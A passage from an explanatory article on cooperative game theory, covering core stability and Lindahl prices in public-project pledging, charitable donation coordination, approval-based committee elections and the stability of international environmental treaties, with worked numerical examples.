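Rodica Brânzei and her co-authors obtained the core in a different way in 2005. In their version, everyone names pledges for all the units at once, each person benefits only if the number of units reaches a certain threshold, and nobody gets a refund. They require a strong equilibrium, in which no group can change its pledges together so that all its members gain, instead of allowing for mistakes. This rules out nobody pledging anything towards the project that costs 12, because Ada and Ben would both gain by funding it together. Core payments are still equilibria, since no member of a group can pay less unless another member pays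 more.

*Undertaking nonharmful or harmful public projects through unit-by-unit contribution* (Shinohara 2020) examines the version without refunds more generally. If more units never harm anyone, every Nash equilibrium with the efficient number of units is also a strong equilibrium and coalition-proof, whether or not the members of a group can pay each other.

This no longer holds if the project harms some people, as when a high-speed railway draws business away from a town. Suppose an extension costs 5, is worth 10 to Ada and costs Ben 6 in lost business. Ada will pay for it, although she and Ben together lose 1. Ben cannot prevent this by making a pledge, since pledges can only add to the project. Shinohara finds that such games may have no strong equilibrium.

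All of these results assume that the people making pledges know each other's values. The organiser does not need to know them.

### Donors who fund several charities

People who have already set money aside for public goods may still disagree about how to divide it. *Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two donors and four charities. One donor has $900 and supports charities A, B and C. The other has $100 and supports C and D. Each wants to maximize the smallest amount that any of her charities receives.

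| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A central fund divides the money equally | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Each donor divides her own money equally | 300 | 300 | 350 | 50 |
| Equilibrium | 300 | 300 | 300 | 100 |

The central fund would give $150 of the first donor's money to D, which she does not support. If each donor divides her own money equally, the second gives $50 each to C and D. But C already has $300 from the first donor, so the second does better by giving all $100 to D, which raises the smallest amount either of her charities receives from $50 to $100. The first donor cannot do better than $300 for each of her charities, so neither donor then wants to change her contributions.

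Brandt and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one equilibrium distribution of the money. No group of donors can improve on it either, for the following reason:

1. In equilibrium, each donor gives only to those of her charities that receive the least. Otherwise, she would gain by moving money to them.
2. Suppose a group of donors changes its donations. Its total budget is fixed, so if the distribution changes at all, some charity must get less from the group than before.
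3. At least one member of the group was giving to that charity, which was therefore among the least funded of those she supports. The charity now has less money, because outsiders keep their donations fixed, so this member is worse off.

In this equilibrium, therefore, no group can make one member better off without making another worse off, which is an even stricter condition than strong equilibrium. It is also the only Lindahl equilibrium. The first donor's personal price per dollar of funding is 1 for A, B and C and zero for D, while the second donor's is zero for C and 1 for D. No donor or group can gain by misreporting which charities they support, so the usual objection to Lindahl prices does not apply. If donors take turns adjusting their donations, the distribution converges to the equilibrium.

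This depends on how donors value the charities. Suppose each of the same two donors cares only about the total amount received by the charities she supports. If each divides her own money equally among them, the first donor's charities receive $950 and the second's receive $400. Neither donor can gain alone, because each already gives everything to charities she supports. But if both gave everything to C, each donor's charities would receive $1,000.

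Even that agreement may not hold if donors favour different charities. Suppose two donors have $100 each. The first values each dollar given to charity A at 3, the second values each dollar given to B at 3, and both value each dollar given to C at 2.

| | Payoff to each donor |
|---|---|
| Each gives to her favourite | 300 |
| Both give to C | 400 |
| One gives to her favourite, the other to C | 500 for the first, 200 for the second |

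Each donor does best by funding her favourite, whatever the other does. Both therefore do so in the only single-donor equilibrium, which leaves them worse off than if they both funded C. But giving everything to C is a Lindahl equilibrium. At a personal price of 1/2, each donor's $100 buys $200 of funding for C, which is worth 400 to her, while her favourite at a price of 1 would give her only 300. Giving everything to C is also in the core, because a donor who left with her own $100 could get no more than 300. However, it is not a single-donor equilibrium, because each donor would switch to her favourite if she expected the other's donation to stay fixed.

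Brandl and colleagues recommend the Nash product rule for donors with such additive preferences. It maximises the product of the donors' payoffs, after raising each payoff to the power of that donor's contribution. In the example, it gives everything to C. More generally, it produces a Lindahl equilibrium and spends each person's contribution only on charities she values. If someone contributes an extra dollar, the charities she values receive at least an extra dollar in total. But Brandl and colleagues prove that a rule that spends each person's money only on her favourite charities cannot always be efficient.

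Donors can also fall between these cases, neither indifferent between charities nor concerned only with the least funded one. In another of Brandt and colleagues' examples, two donors have 6 each. One scores the outcome by multiplying the amounts charities A and B receive, and the other by multiplying the amounts B and C receive. In the single-donor equilibrium, each charity gets 4 and both scores are 16. If B got 6 and A and C got 3 each, both scores would be 18.

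When charities can use only a limited amount of money, the Nash product rule can choose an allocation outside the core. Lindahl equilibrium still satisfies a weaker form of the core, in which a coalition can block only if every member gains. In an example scaled from Kroer and Peters, two donors have $50 each. One supports only a charity that can use $25, and the other supports only a charity with no limit. If each pays only for the charity she supports, the Lindahl equilibrium leaves $25 unspent. The second donor would like to use that money, but the first would gain nothing by joining her because her own charity has all it can use. Kroer and Peters also found the first efficient method for calculating Lindahl equilibria with such limits, to any desired accuracy.

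### Electing a committee with equal budgets

We can also use personal prices to test choices among indivisible goods. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo choose 18 of 20 films for a festival. Ada and Ben both like ten of the films. Only Ada likes one other film, only Ben likes another, and only Cleo likes the remaining eight. Each wants the festival to show as many films they like as possible.

This is an approval-based committee election, in which n voters each approve some of the candidates and together choose a committee of k. A committee is in the core if no group of voters can fill its proportional share of the places in a way that gives every member of the group more approved candidates than the committee does. For example, two of the three people at the festival can fill 12 of the 18 places.

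Suppose they show the ten films that Ada and Ben share and all eight of Cleo's. Ada and Ben then get ten films each. But if the two of them claimed their 12 places, they could show every film that either of them likes and get 11 each, so the programme is outside the core. Replacing two of Cleo's films with the one film that only Ada likes and the one that only Ben likes gives Ada and Ben 11 films each and leaves Cleo with six.

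Munagala, Shen and Wang (2022), in *Auditing for Core Stability in Participatory Budgeting*, introduced Lindahl priceability for such elections. Each voter gets an equal budget of k/n, which is 6 for the festival. A committee is Lindahl priceable if there are non-negative personal prices that meet two conditions:

- the prices of each candidate, added up over all voters, are at most 1;
- for each voter, any set with more approved candidates than the committee contains costs more than her budget.

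The revised programme meets these conditions. If each of Cleo's films costs her 0.9, any seven of them cost 6.3, which is more than she has. Ada and Ben already get every film they like. The original programme does not meet the conditions, because the 11 films Ada likes would have to cost her more than 6, and the 11 Ben likes would have to cost him more than 6. Together that is more than 12, but only 12 films are involved, so their total price can be at most 12.

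This argument applies to any blocking coalition. Suppose a group S wants to replace the committee with a set T that is no larger than S's share of the places.

1. If every member prefers T, it costs each of them more than k/n. Together, they would pay more than |S|k/n, where |S| is the number of members.
2. The prices of each candidate add up to at most 1, so the members would pay at most |T| for the whole set.
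3. The set T therefore contains more than |S|k/n candidates, which is more than the group can claim.

Every Lindahl-priceable committee is therefore in the core. *Approximate Core for Committee Selection via Multilinear Extension and Market Clearing* (Munagala, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the equivalent of Foley's proof for committees that can include fractions of candidates. However, not every committee in the core is Lindahl priceable. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) uses automated reasoning to find counterexamples.

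Lindahl priceability is also easier to check than membership in the core. Linear programming can test it quickly, while checking whether a committee is in the core is coNP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that always works.

### When such committees exist

If committees could include fractions of candidates, a Lindahl equilibrium would always exist. Until 2026, it was an open question whether the core could be empty when committees include only whole candidates.

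Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) proved in *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* that the core is never empty if voters have at most seven different lists of approved candidates. They started from a Lindahl equilibrium, which can include fractions of candidates, and rounded the fractions. With up to five lists, there is always a committee that gives every voter at least as many approved candidates as the fractional equilibrium does, rounded down.

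With six lists, this may be impossible. Suppose a festival has three places for films, and six people form two groups of three. Within each group, every pair shares a film that only they like. Showing half of each film would give everyone the equivalent of one film. But any three whole films include two from the same group, and those two share a fan, so the three films reach at most five people and at least one person gets nothing. That person cannot block alone, because she can claim only half a place, and under the Lindahl prices, no larger coalition that includes her can block either.

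Another approach uses proportional approval voting, which Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895. Each voter adds 1 to a committee's score for her first approved member, 1/2 for her second, 1/3 for her third and so on, and the committee with the highest score wins. In *Approval-Based Apportionment*, Gölz and Yaghoubizade (2026) study elections in which a candidate can win several places, as a party can in a parliament. They prove that a result in such an election is Lindahl priceable exactly when giving any candidate one more place would raise the score by less than n/k. The winner under Thiele's rule always meets this condition, so these elections always have a Lindahl-priceable result.

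If each candidate can win only one place, Thiele's rule may choose a committee outside the core. At the festival, it chooses the original programme, with ten films for Ada and Ben and eight for Cleo. If the festival could repeat films, the rule would give 12 places to films that Ada and Ben share and six to Cleo's.

Later in 2026, Becker, Greger and Peters settled the question in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*. They proved that the core is never empty, however many voters and candidates there are, and that there is always a committee with a stronger property, which Gölz and Yaghoubizade had called frugal Lindahl priceability. It requires that a voter's price for an approved committee member never exceed her price for an approved candidate who lost. A Lindahl-priceable committee therefore always exists too.

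The proof replaces the prices with payments. Each voter divides her budget between the committee members she approves and a reserve that is at least as large as any of her payments. No member may receive more than 1, and the supporters of any losing candidate must have a combined reserve of less than 1. In the revised festival programme, for instance, Ada and Ben each pay 0.5 for each of their 11 films and keep 0.5 in reserve, while Cleo pays 6/7 for each of her six and keeps 6/7.

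If Ada and Ben divided their budgets equally over the programme that Thiele's rule chooses, each would pay 6/11 for every film they share, and together they would exceed the limit of 1. Becker and colleagues' new rule chooses the committee and the payments together, and favours payments that divide each budget as evenly as this limit allows. At the best committee, the supporters of a losing candidate cannot have enough in reserve to buy her a place, because swapping her for some member would then improve the rule's objective. A series of such swaps also finds a suitable committee quickly. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found the rule and the proof in a long session with the three researchers, and the ABCVotingLean project has verified the existence theorem in the proof checker Lean.

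The result depends on voters caring only about how many of their approved candidates win. In *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting*, Song and Nguyen (2026) let voters rank whole committees in any order, as long as adding candidates never makes a committee worse.

| What voters choose | Do suitable Lindahl prices always exist? | Is the core ever empty? |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions of candidates, by approval | Yes | No |
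| Candidates who can win several places, by approval | Yes | No |
| Candidates who can win one place each, by approval | Yes | No |
| Whole committees, by ranking | Only in a relaxed form | Yes |

In Song and Nguyen's relaxed form, each voter's budget is random, and her choice must match the collective choice only where her price is positive. They use it to show that a committee in the 6.24-approximate core always exists, meaning that a group can block it only if the group is more than 6.24 times as large as the core would normally require. The best previous factor was 32, and no factor below 2 can be guaranteed for every election of this kind.

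## Leaving an agreement: whether the other members stay together

A country that leaves a treaty on air pollution still benefits from the cleaner air that the remaining members pay for. How much it benefits depends on whether those members keep the treaty going or abandon it. Economists who make different assumptions about what the remaining members will do have reached opposite conclusions about whether a worldwide agreement can last.

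### Ten countries and a treaty

Suppose ten identical countries each choose how much pollution to prevent, or abate. Each unit abated anywhere is worth 1 to every country, and abating q units costs the country that does it q²/2. If total abatement is Q, that country's payoff is Q − q²/2.

A country acting alone abates 1 unit, because each further unit would cost it more than the 1 that unit is worth to it. If all ten act alone, each gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. Members of a treaty maximise their joint payoff. If the treaty has k members, each unit is worth k to them together, so each member abates k units. With all ten in the treaty, each abates 10 units and gets 100 − 50 = 50.

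An agreement is internally stable if no member gains by leaving while the others stay together, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. Claude d'Aspremont and his co-authors introduced these conditions in 1983 to study cartels, whose members restrict output to raise the price. A firm that leaves can sell as much as it likes while the remaining members keep the price high. In the early 1990s, Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco, and separately Scott Barrett, applied the conditions to environmental treaties.

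Finus and McGinty (2015) point out in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* that the two conditions together describe a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each country chooses whether to be a member. A country that leaves expects the others to remain members but to abate less. In the example, the other nine each cut their abatement from 10 to 9 because they no longer take the leaver's benefit into account.

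For a member of a treaty with k members, leaving has two effects:

- It reduces its own abatement from k to 1. This saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs and loses k − 1 in benefits, for a net gain of (k − 1)²/2.
- The other k − 1 members each abate one unit less, which costs the leaver k − 1.

When a treaty has more than three members (k > 3), a member gains more than it loses by leaving. A treaty can therefore be internally stable only if it has at most three members, however many countries there are.

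| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | What a member would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 65.5 |
| 10 | 50 | | 81.5 |

A treaty with three members is also externally stable, because a fourth country would get 14 by joining and 15.5 by staying out. But it raises the ten countries' total payoff only from 95 to 143, whereas a treaty among all ten would raise it to 500. Barrett called this kind of result the paradox of cooperation, because stable treaties achieve little when there is most to gain.

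### Four assumptions about outsiders

The alpha-, gamma- and delta-cores differ in how a deviating coalition expects outsiders to react. The list below adds the beta assumption and gives the payoff to one country that leaves the ten-member treaty.

- **Alpha:** The deviating coalition chooses its actions first, and outsiders then do whatever hurts it most. The leaver gets 0.5, because the worst the others can do is abate nothing.
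- **Beta:** Outsiders again do their worst, but the coalition can respond to what they do. The leaver still gets 0.5, because its best choice is to abate 1 unit whatever the others do.
- **Gamma:** Outsiders act separately. The leaver gets 9.5.
- **Delta:** Outsiders stay together. The leaver gets 81.5.

(If the other nine kept abating 10 units each, as the definition of strong equilibrium assumes, the leaver would get 90.5.)

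Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens introduced the gamma-core in the 1990s. In the example, it includes the equal division that gives each country 50. More generally, equal treatment in a treaty among all n countries gives each a payoff of n²/2. A coalition of k countries that left would get k²/2 + n − k for each member under the gamma assumption. The first payoff exceeds the second by

(n − k)(n + k − 2)/2,

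which is never negative. No coalition can therefore improve on equal treatment, however large n is.

Internal stability uses the delta assumption only for departures by one country, while the delta-core also applies it to departures by groups. If three of the ten countries leave together and the other seven stay together, the three get 53.5 each, so they gain too. Under the gamma assumption they would get only 11.5 each.

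*A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games* (Chander, 2015) includes the general result that the delta-core lies within the gamma-core whenever outsiders benefit from cooperation among others. In the ten-country example, the delta-core is empty because the countries could claim 81.5 each, or 815 in total, and only 500 is available.

A full treaty fails the test of internal stability, which assumes that the other nine countries stay together when one leaves, but passes the gamma-core test, which assumes that they break up. A country that leaves gets 81.5 if the others stay together and 9.5 if they break up.

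### Would the others break up?

The obvious objection to the gamma assumption is that the nine countries would hurt themselves by breaking up. Each gets 41.5 if they stay together and 9.5 if they separate. Barrett argued in 2003 that the threat is not credible for this reason. Chander (2003), in *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation*, also reports the complaint that the assumption is arbitrary, and that the groups the remaining countries form should follow from the theory.

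Chander and Tulkens assumed that when some countries leave a treaty, the rest act separately. They first defended this assumption as a form of pessimism. Separate action is the worst way the remaining countries could group themselves for those that left, so a pessimist would stay in the treaty. Although this explains why a country might fear a break-up, it doesn't explain why the others would go through with it.

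Chander later suggested that the nine countries might separate because the break-up might not be final. Everyone would then be worse off than under the full treaty and would have reason to negotiate again, so the nine would be choosing between 41.5 now and 50 later. In his repeated game, failed talks restart after one period. If a payoff one period from now is worth a fraction d of the same payoff today, the nine prefer to break up when 50d > 41.5, which means d > 0.83.

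The argument also applies when more countries leave. If three countries leave and the other seven stay together, the seven get 33.5 each, so they too would rather break up and start again. The three that left would then drop to 11.5 and would also want to return to the full treaty. Chander proves that when identical countries split into groups, members of the largest group always get less than they would in the full treaty, so some group always has a reason to break up.

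When there are more countries, the remaining ones must be more patient to be willing to break up after one leaves. With 100 identical countries, the remaining 99 would each get 4,901.5 by staying together and 5,000 if the leaver returned. They would break up only if d were greater than 0.98.

In Chander's own example, three countries get 1/3 each if all cooperate and zero if none do. If only two cooperate, they get 1/8 each, and the third gets 3/8. The pair would therefore break up if d/3 were greater than 1/8. Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra reached a different conclusion in 1997 by assuming that groups can split but never merge. A break-up is then final, so the pair stays together. Carraro and Siniscalco's approach gives the same result because it assumes that countries consider only their immediate payoffs.

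Even when groups can merge, the pair has no reason to break up if they expect the third country to refuse to join every time the talks restart. Breaking up would only delay their payoff of 1/8, so they stay together. The third country expects this, so it stays out and gets 3/8. This is also an equilibrium, however patient the countries are.

Chander acknowledges that the game has several equilibria. He argues that countries would choose the one in which all three cooperate because, of the equilibria that treat them alike, it gives them the most. But the third country does better in the equilibrium where it stays out. Chander shows that breaking up can be rational, but whether countries would break up depends on what they expect from each other.

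His 2015 paper develops the argument using farsighted stability. For an arrangement to be stable in this sense, there must be a series of moves leading to it from any other arrangement, and everyone who makes a move must end up no worse off than before that move. An equal division among the ten countries meets this condition, but the definition doesn't require that the countries would follow those moves.

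Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, accept that the other members might tolerate the loss of an unimportant country. They consider it irrational to tolerate the loss of one that could abate a great deal or would have paid a large part of the costs. They also object to a model by Eric Maskin in which the full group fails to form, because it assumes the conclusion by letting a player break off communication with the others. They report that Maskin agreed that the full group would form in his public-good example without that assumption.

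A treaty can also make its survival depend on full participation. Chander gives the example of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which can come into force only if all current and potential nuclear powers join. Such a rule makes the threat credible, but it lets one country block the treaty. Chander also asked whether the remaining countries would abandon the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases after the United States refused to take part. They did not, and the protocol came into force in 2005.

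### When countries differ

The limit of three members applies to identical countries with the payoffs described above. Finus and McGinty study the same kind of game with countries whose benefits and costs of abatement differ. If the countries differ in only one of these respects and cannot pay each other, stable treaties are usually even smaller. But if the countries that benefit most can also abate most cheaply, a treaty among all countries can be stable without payments.

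Payments make full treaties possible in many more cases. Suppose one rich country values each unit of abatement at 20 but cannot abate. Nine poorer countries value each unit at 1, and each can abate q units at a cost of q²/2. In a full treaty, each of the nine abates 29 units, for a total of 261. Each spends 420.5 but values the total abatement at only 261, so the rich country has to pay them.

A country's exit payoff is what it would get by leaving alone if the others stayed together. If a poorer country left, the other eight poorer countries would abate 28 units each, and it would get 224.5. If the rich country left, the nine poorer countries would abate only 9 units each, and it would get 1,620. The ten exit payoffs add up to 3,640.5, while the full treaty produces 3,784.5. Payments can therefore give every country more than its exit payoff, which makes the treaty stable. The treaty also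 produces far more than the 256.5 the ten countries would get in total without any agreement.

Two rules for setting the payments differ mainly in their starting point. Chander and Tulkens start with what each country would get without an agreement, then divide the gain in proportion to how much each country values an extra unit of abatement. The rule Finus and McGinty use starts with each country's exit payoff and divides whatever is left, here equally.

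| | No agreement | Chander and Tulkens's rule | Exit payoff | Rule based on exit payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rich country | 180 | 2,613.1 | 1,620 | 1,634.4 |
| Each poorer country | 8.5 | 130.2 | 224.5 | 238.9 |

Both divisions are in the gamma-core. But any of the poorer countries that expected the others to stay together would leave under Chander and Tulkens's rule, though not under the other rule.

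### Can a division always pass both tests?

Tulkens (2014), in *Internal vs. Core Coalitional Stability in the Environmental Externality Game*, argues that the two approaches are compatible, although internal stability is possible in fewer games. A division can give every country its exit payoff only if these payoffs add up to no more than the full treaty produces. The gamma-core needs no such condition, since Carsten Helm proved in 2001 that it is never empty in the games Tulkens considers.

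This part of the argument holds, as the ten identical countries illustrate, but it does not imply that every internally stable division is in the gamma-core. Tulkens's diagrams of three-country games show that the set of internally stable divisions can contain the gamma-core or be contained in it.

Tulkens also claims that some division passes both tests whenever the full treaty earns enough to cover every country's exit payoff. His proof adapts Helm's, which shows that no timetable of part-time coalitions can earn more than the full treaty. Tulkens replaces what each country would get alone with its exit payoff, and says that this does not affect the proof. But the proof never uses the condition that the treaty earns enough to cover the exit payoffs. If the proof were valid, it would also show that ten identical countries could share 815 when only 500 is available.

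The claim is nevertheless correct for three countries. One country's exit payoff is calculated with the other two staying together, and the pair's payoff in the gamma-core test is calculated with the third country on its own. These are the same situation, so the two payoffs cannot add up to more than the full treaty produces. With more countries, the two tests may be based on situations that cannot occur at the same time.

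For example, suppose two industrial countries value each unit of abatement at 7 and can abate q units at a cost of q²/2. Three small countries value each unit at 1 and cannot abate.

1. In a full treaty, a unit is worth 17 to all five together. The industrial countries abate 17 units each, and the total payoff is 17 × 34 − 289 = 289.
2. If one small country leaves, the industrial countries still abate 16 units each, so its exit payoff is 32.
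3. If one industrial country leaves, it abates 7 units and the other abates 10. Its exit payoff is 7 × 17 − 24.5 = 94.5.
4. The five exit payoffs add up to 285, so the full treaty can afford them.
5. If the two industrial countries leave together, they abate 14 units each and get 14 × 28 − 196 = 196 in total.

A division that passes both tests would have to give the industrial countries at least 196 together and the small countries at least 32 each. That adds up to 292, 3 more than the full treaty produces. Each test can be passed separately, however. If the industrial countries get 100 each and the small countries share the remaining 89 equally, the division is in the gamma-core, but each small country would leave if it expected the other four to stay together.

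### Simulations of climate treaties

Economists have also applied both tests to climate models, which use estimates of the cost of abatement in different parts of the world and the damage it would prevent. The CWS model, which Johan Eyckmans and Tulkens introduced in 2003, divides the world into six regions. They found an agreement among all six regions that lies in the gamma-core, and Thierry Bréchet, François Gerard and Tulkens confirmed this result in 2011. In the same study, these three also compared the two tests and often found no internally stable agreement among all the regions.

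Eyckmans and Michael Finus used the same model to examine all 203 ways of dividing the six regions into groups. For each one, they calculated what the groups would do and checked whether any region would want to leave or join a group. Tulkens reports that their work confirmed that an agreement among all six regions was not internally stable. Barbara Buchner and Carraro ran similar simulations with another climate model, FEEM-RICE.

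The tests also give different results in simulations where the countries are not identical. The simulations cannot show which test is more realistic, because the researchers decide in advance how the remaining regions will react to a departure.

### Agreements that allow for free riders

Furusawa and Konishi (2011), in *Contributing or Free-Riding?*, combine the two approaches in a different way. They allow some people to stay outside an agreement and enjoy a public good without paying for it. An arrangement specifies who contributes, how much of the good they buy and how they share the cost. It is in the free-riding-proof core if it meets three conditions:

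- No group of contributors would do better by leaving and paying for the good on its own.
- No contributor would gain by leaving while the others stayed together and bought the amount that was best for them.
- No other group could make an arrangement that met the first two conditions and was better for at least one of its members and worse for none.

The definition treats departures by groups and individuals differently. The first condition assumes that a group that leaves will get no help from anyone else, while the second assumes that the remaining contributors will carry on after one person leaves.

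Suppose four towns, A, B, C and D, could build a flood barrier. Each unit of height is worth 11, 5, 3 and 1 to them respectively, and a barrier of height h costs h²/2. If all four contribute, they build it to a height of 20 and get a total payoff of 200. But if the other three would still build a barrier together, A could get 99 by leaving, B could get 75, C could get 51 and D could get 19. These add up to 244, so however the towns split the 200, at least one would gain by leaving.

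Five groups of contributors can form a stable arrangement.

| Contributors | Height | Total payoff to contributors | Total payoff to all four towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and D | 17 | 144.5 | 195.5 |
| A and B | 16 | 128 | 192 |
| A, C and D | 15 | 112.5 | 187.5 |
| A and C | 14 | 98 | 182 |
| B and C | 8 | 32 | 128 |

A and B can include D but not C. If C joined, the barrier would be higher, and all three would gain more by leaving. They would need 206 in total to stay, but the group would produce only 180.5. Including D raises the barrier by only one unit. A, B and D would need 142 in total to stay, and they would produce 144.5.

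The arrangement between B and C survives because it suits A, the town that values the barrier most. A gets 88 without paying anything, and could get at most 73 by contributing to any arrangement that met the first two conditions. If the towns made voluntary contributions instead, A would build a barrier of height 11 by itself and the total payoff would be 159.5, so an agreement can produce a lower total payoff than no agreement. This is possible because A can commit to staying out before the others decide how much to build.

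Furusawa and Konishi prove that the free-riding-proof core is never empty for public goods of this kind. They also consider a two-stage game in which people decide whether to take part and then how much to pay. They show that the free-riding-proof core contains exactly the outcomes of this game's perfectly coalition-proof equilibria, in which no group can gain from a joint deviation that is itself stable. The outcome is usually inefficient, as it is for the four towns.

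The problem gets worse as the number of participants grows. Suppose each town is replaced by many smaller ones that together value the barrier as much as the original did. If one small town leaves, the others make the barrier only slightly lower. The town therefore loses very little by leaving and will agree to pay very little to stay. Furusawa and Konishi prove that the amount of the public good shrinks towards zero as each town is split into more small ones. The ordinary core does not have this problem, because a small town that left would have to pay for a barrier on its own.

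### Lindahl prices and the gamma-core

A Lindahl outcome is always in the ordinary core, but it can be outside the gamma-core, because someone who leaves may still benefit from what others buy for themselves. This happens in the park example without Cleo, where Ben is better off letting Ada pay for a smaller park than paying his Lindahl price.

Nishimura (2008), in *A Lindahl Solution to International Emissions Trading*, finds the same problem in a model where countries trade permits to pollute. Each country receives a share of the permits instead of paying a personal price, and the shares are set so that all countries agree on the total amount of pollution. In each of his two-country examples, one country does worse than it would without an agreement. In one example, a country spends more on permits than it gains from cleaner air. Nishimura also finds that the efficient amount of pollution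 can leave one country worse off if the countries make no payments to each other. The country that gains would have to compensate the other to keep both in the agreement.
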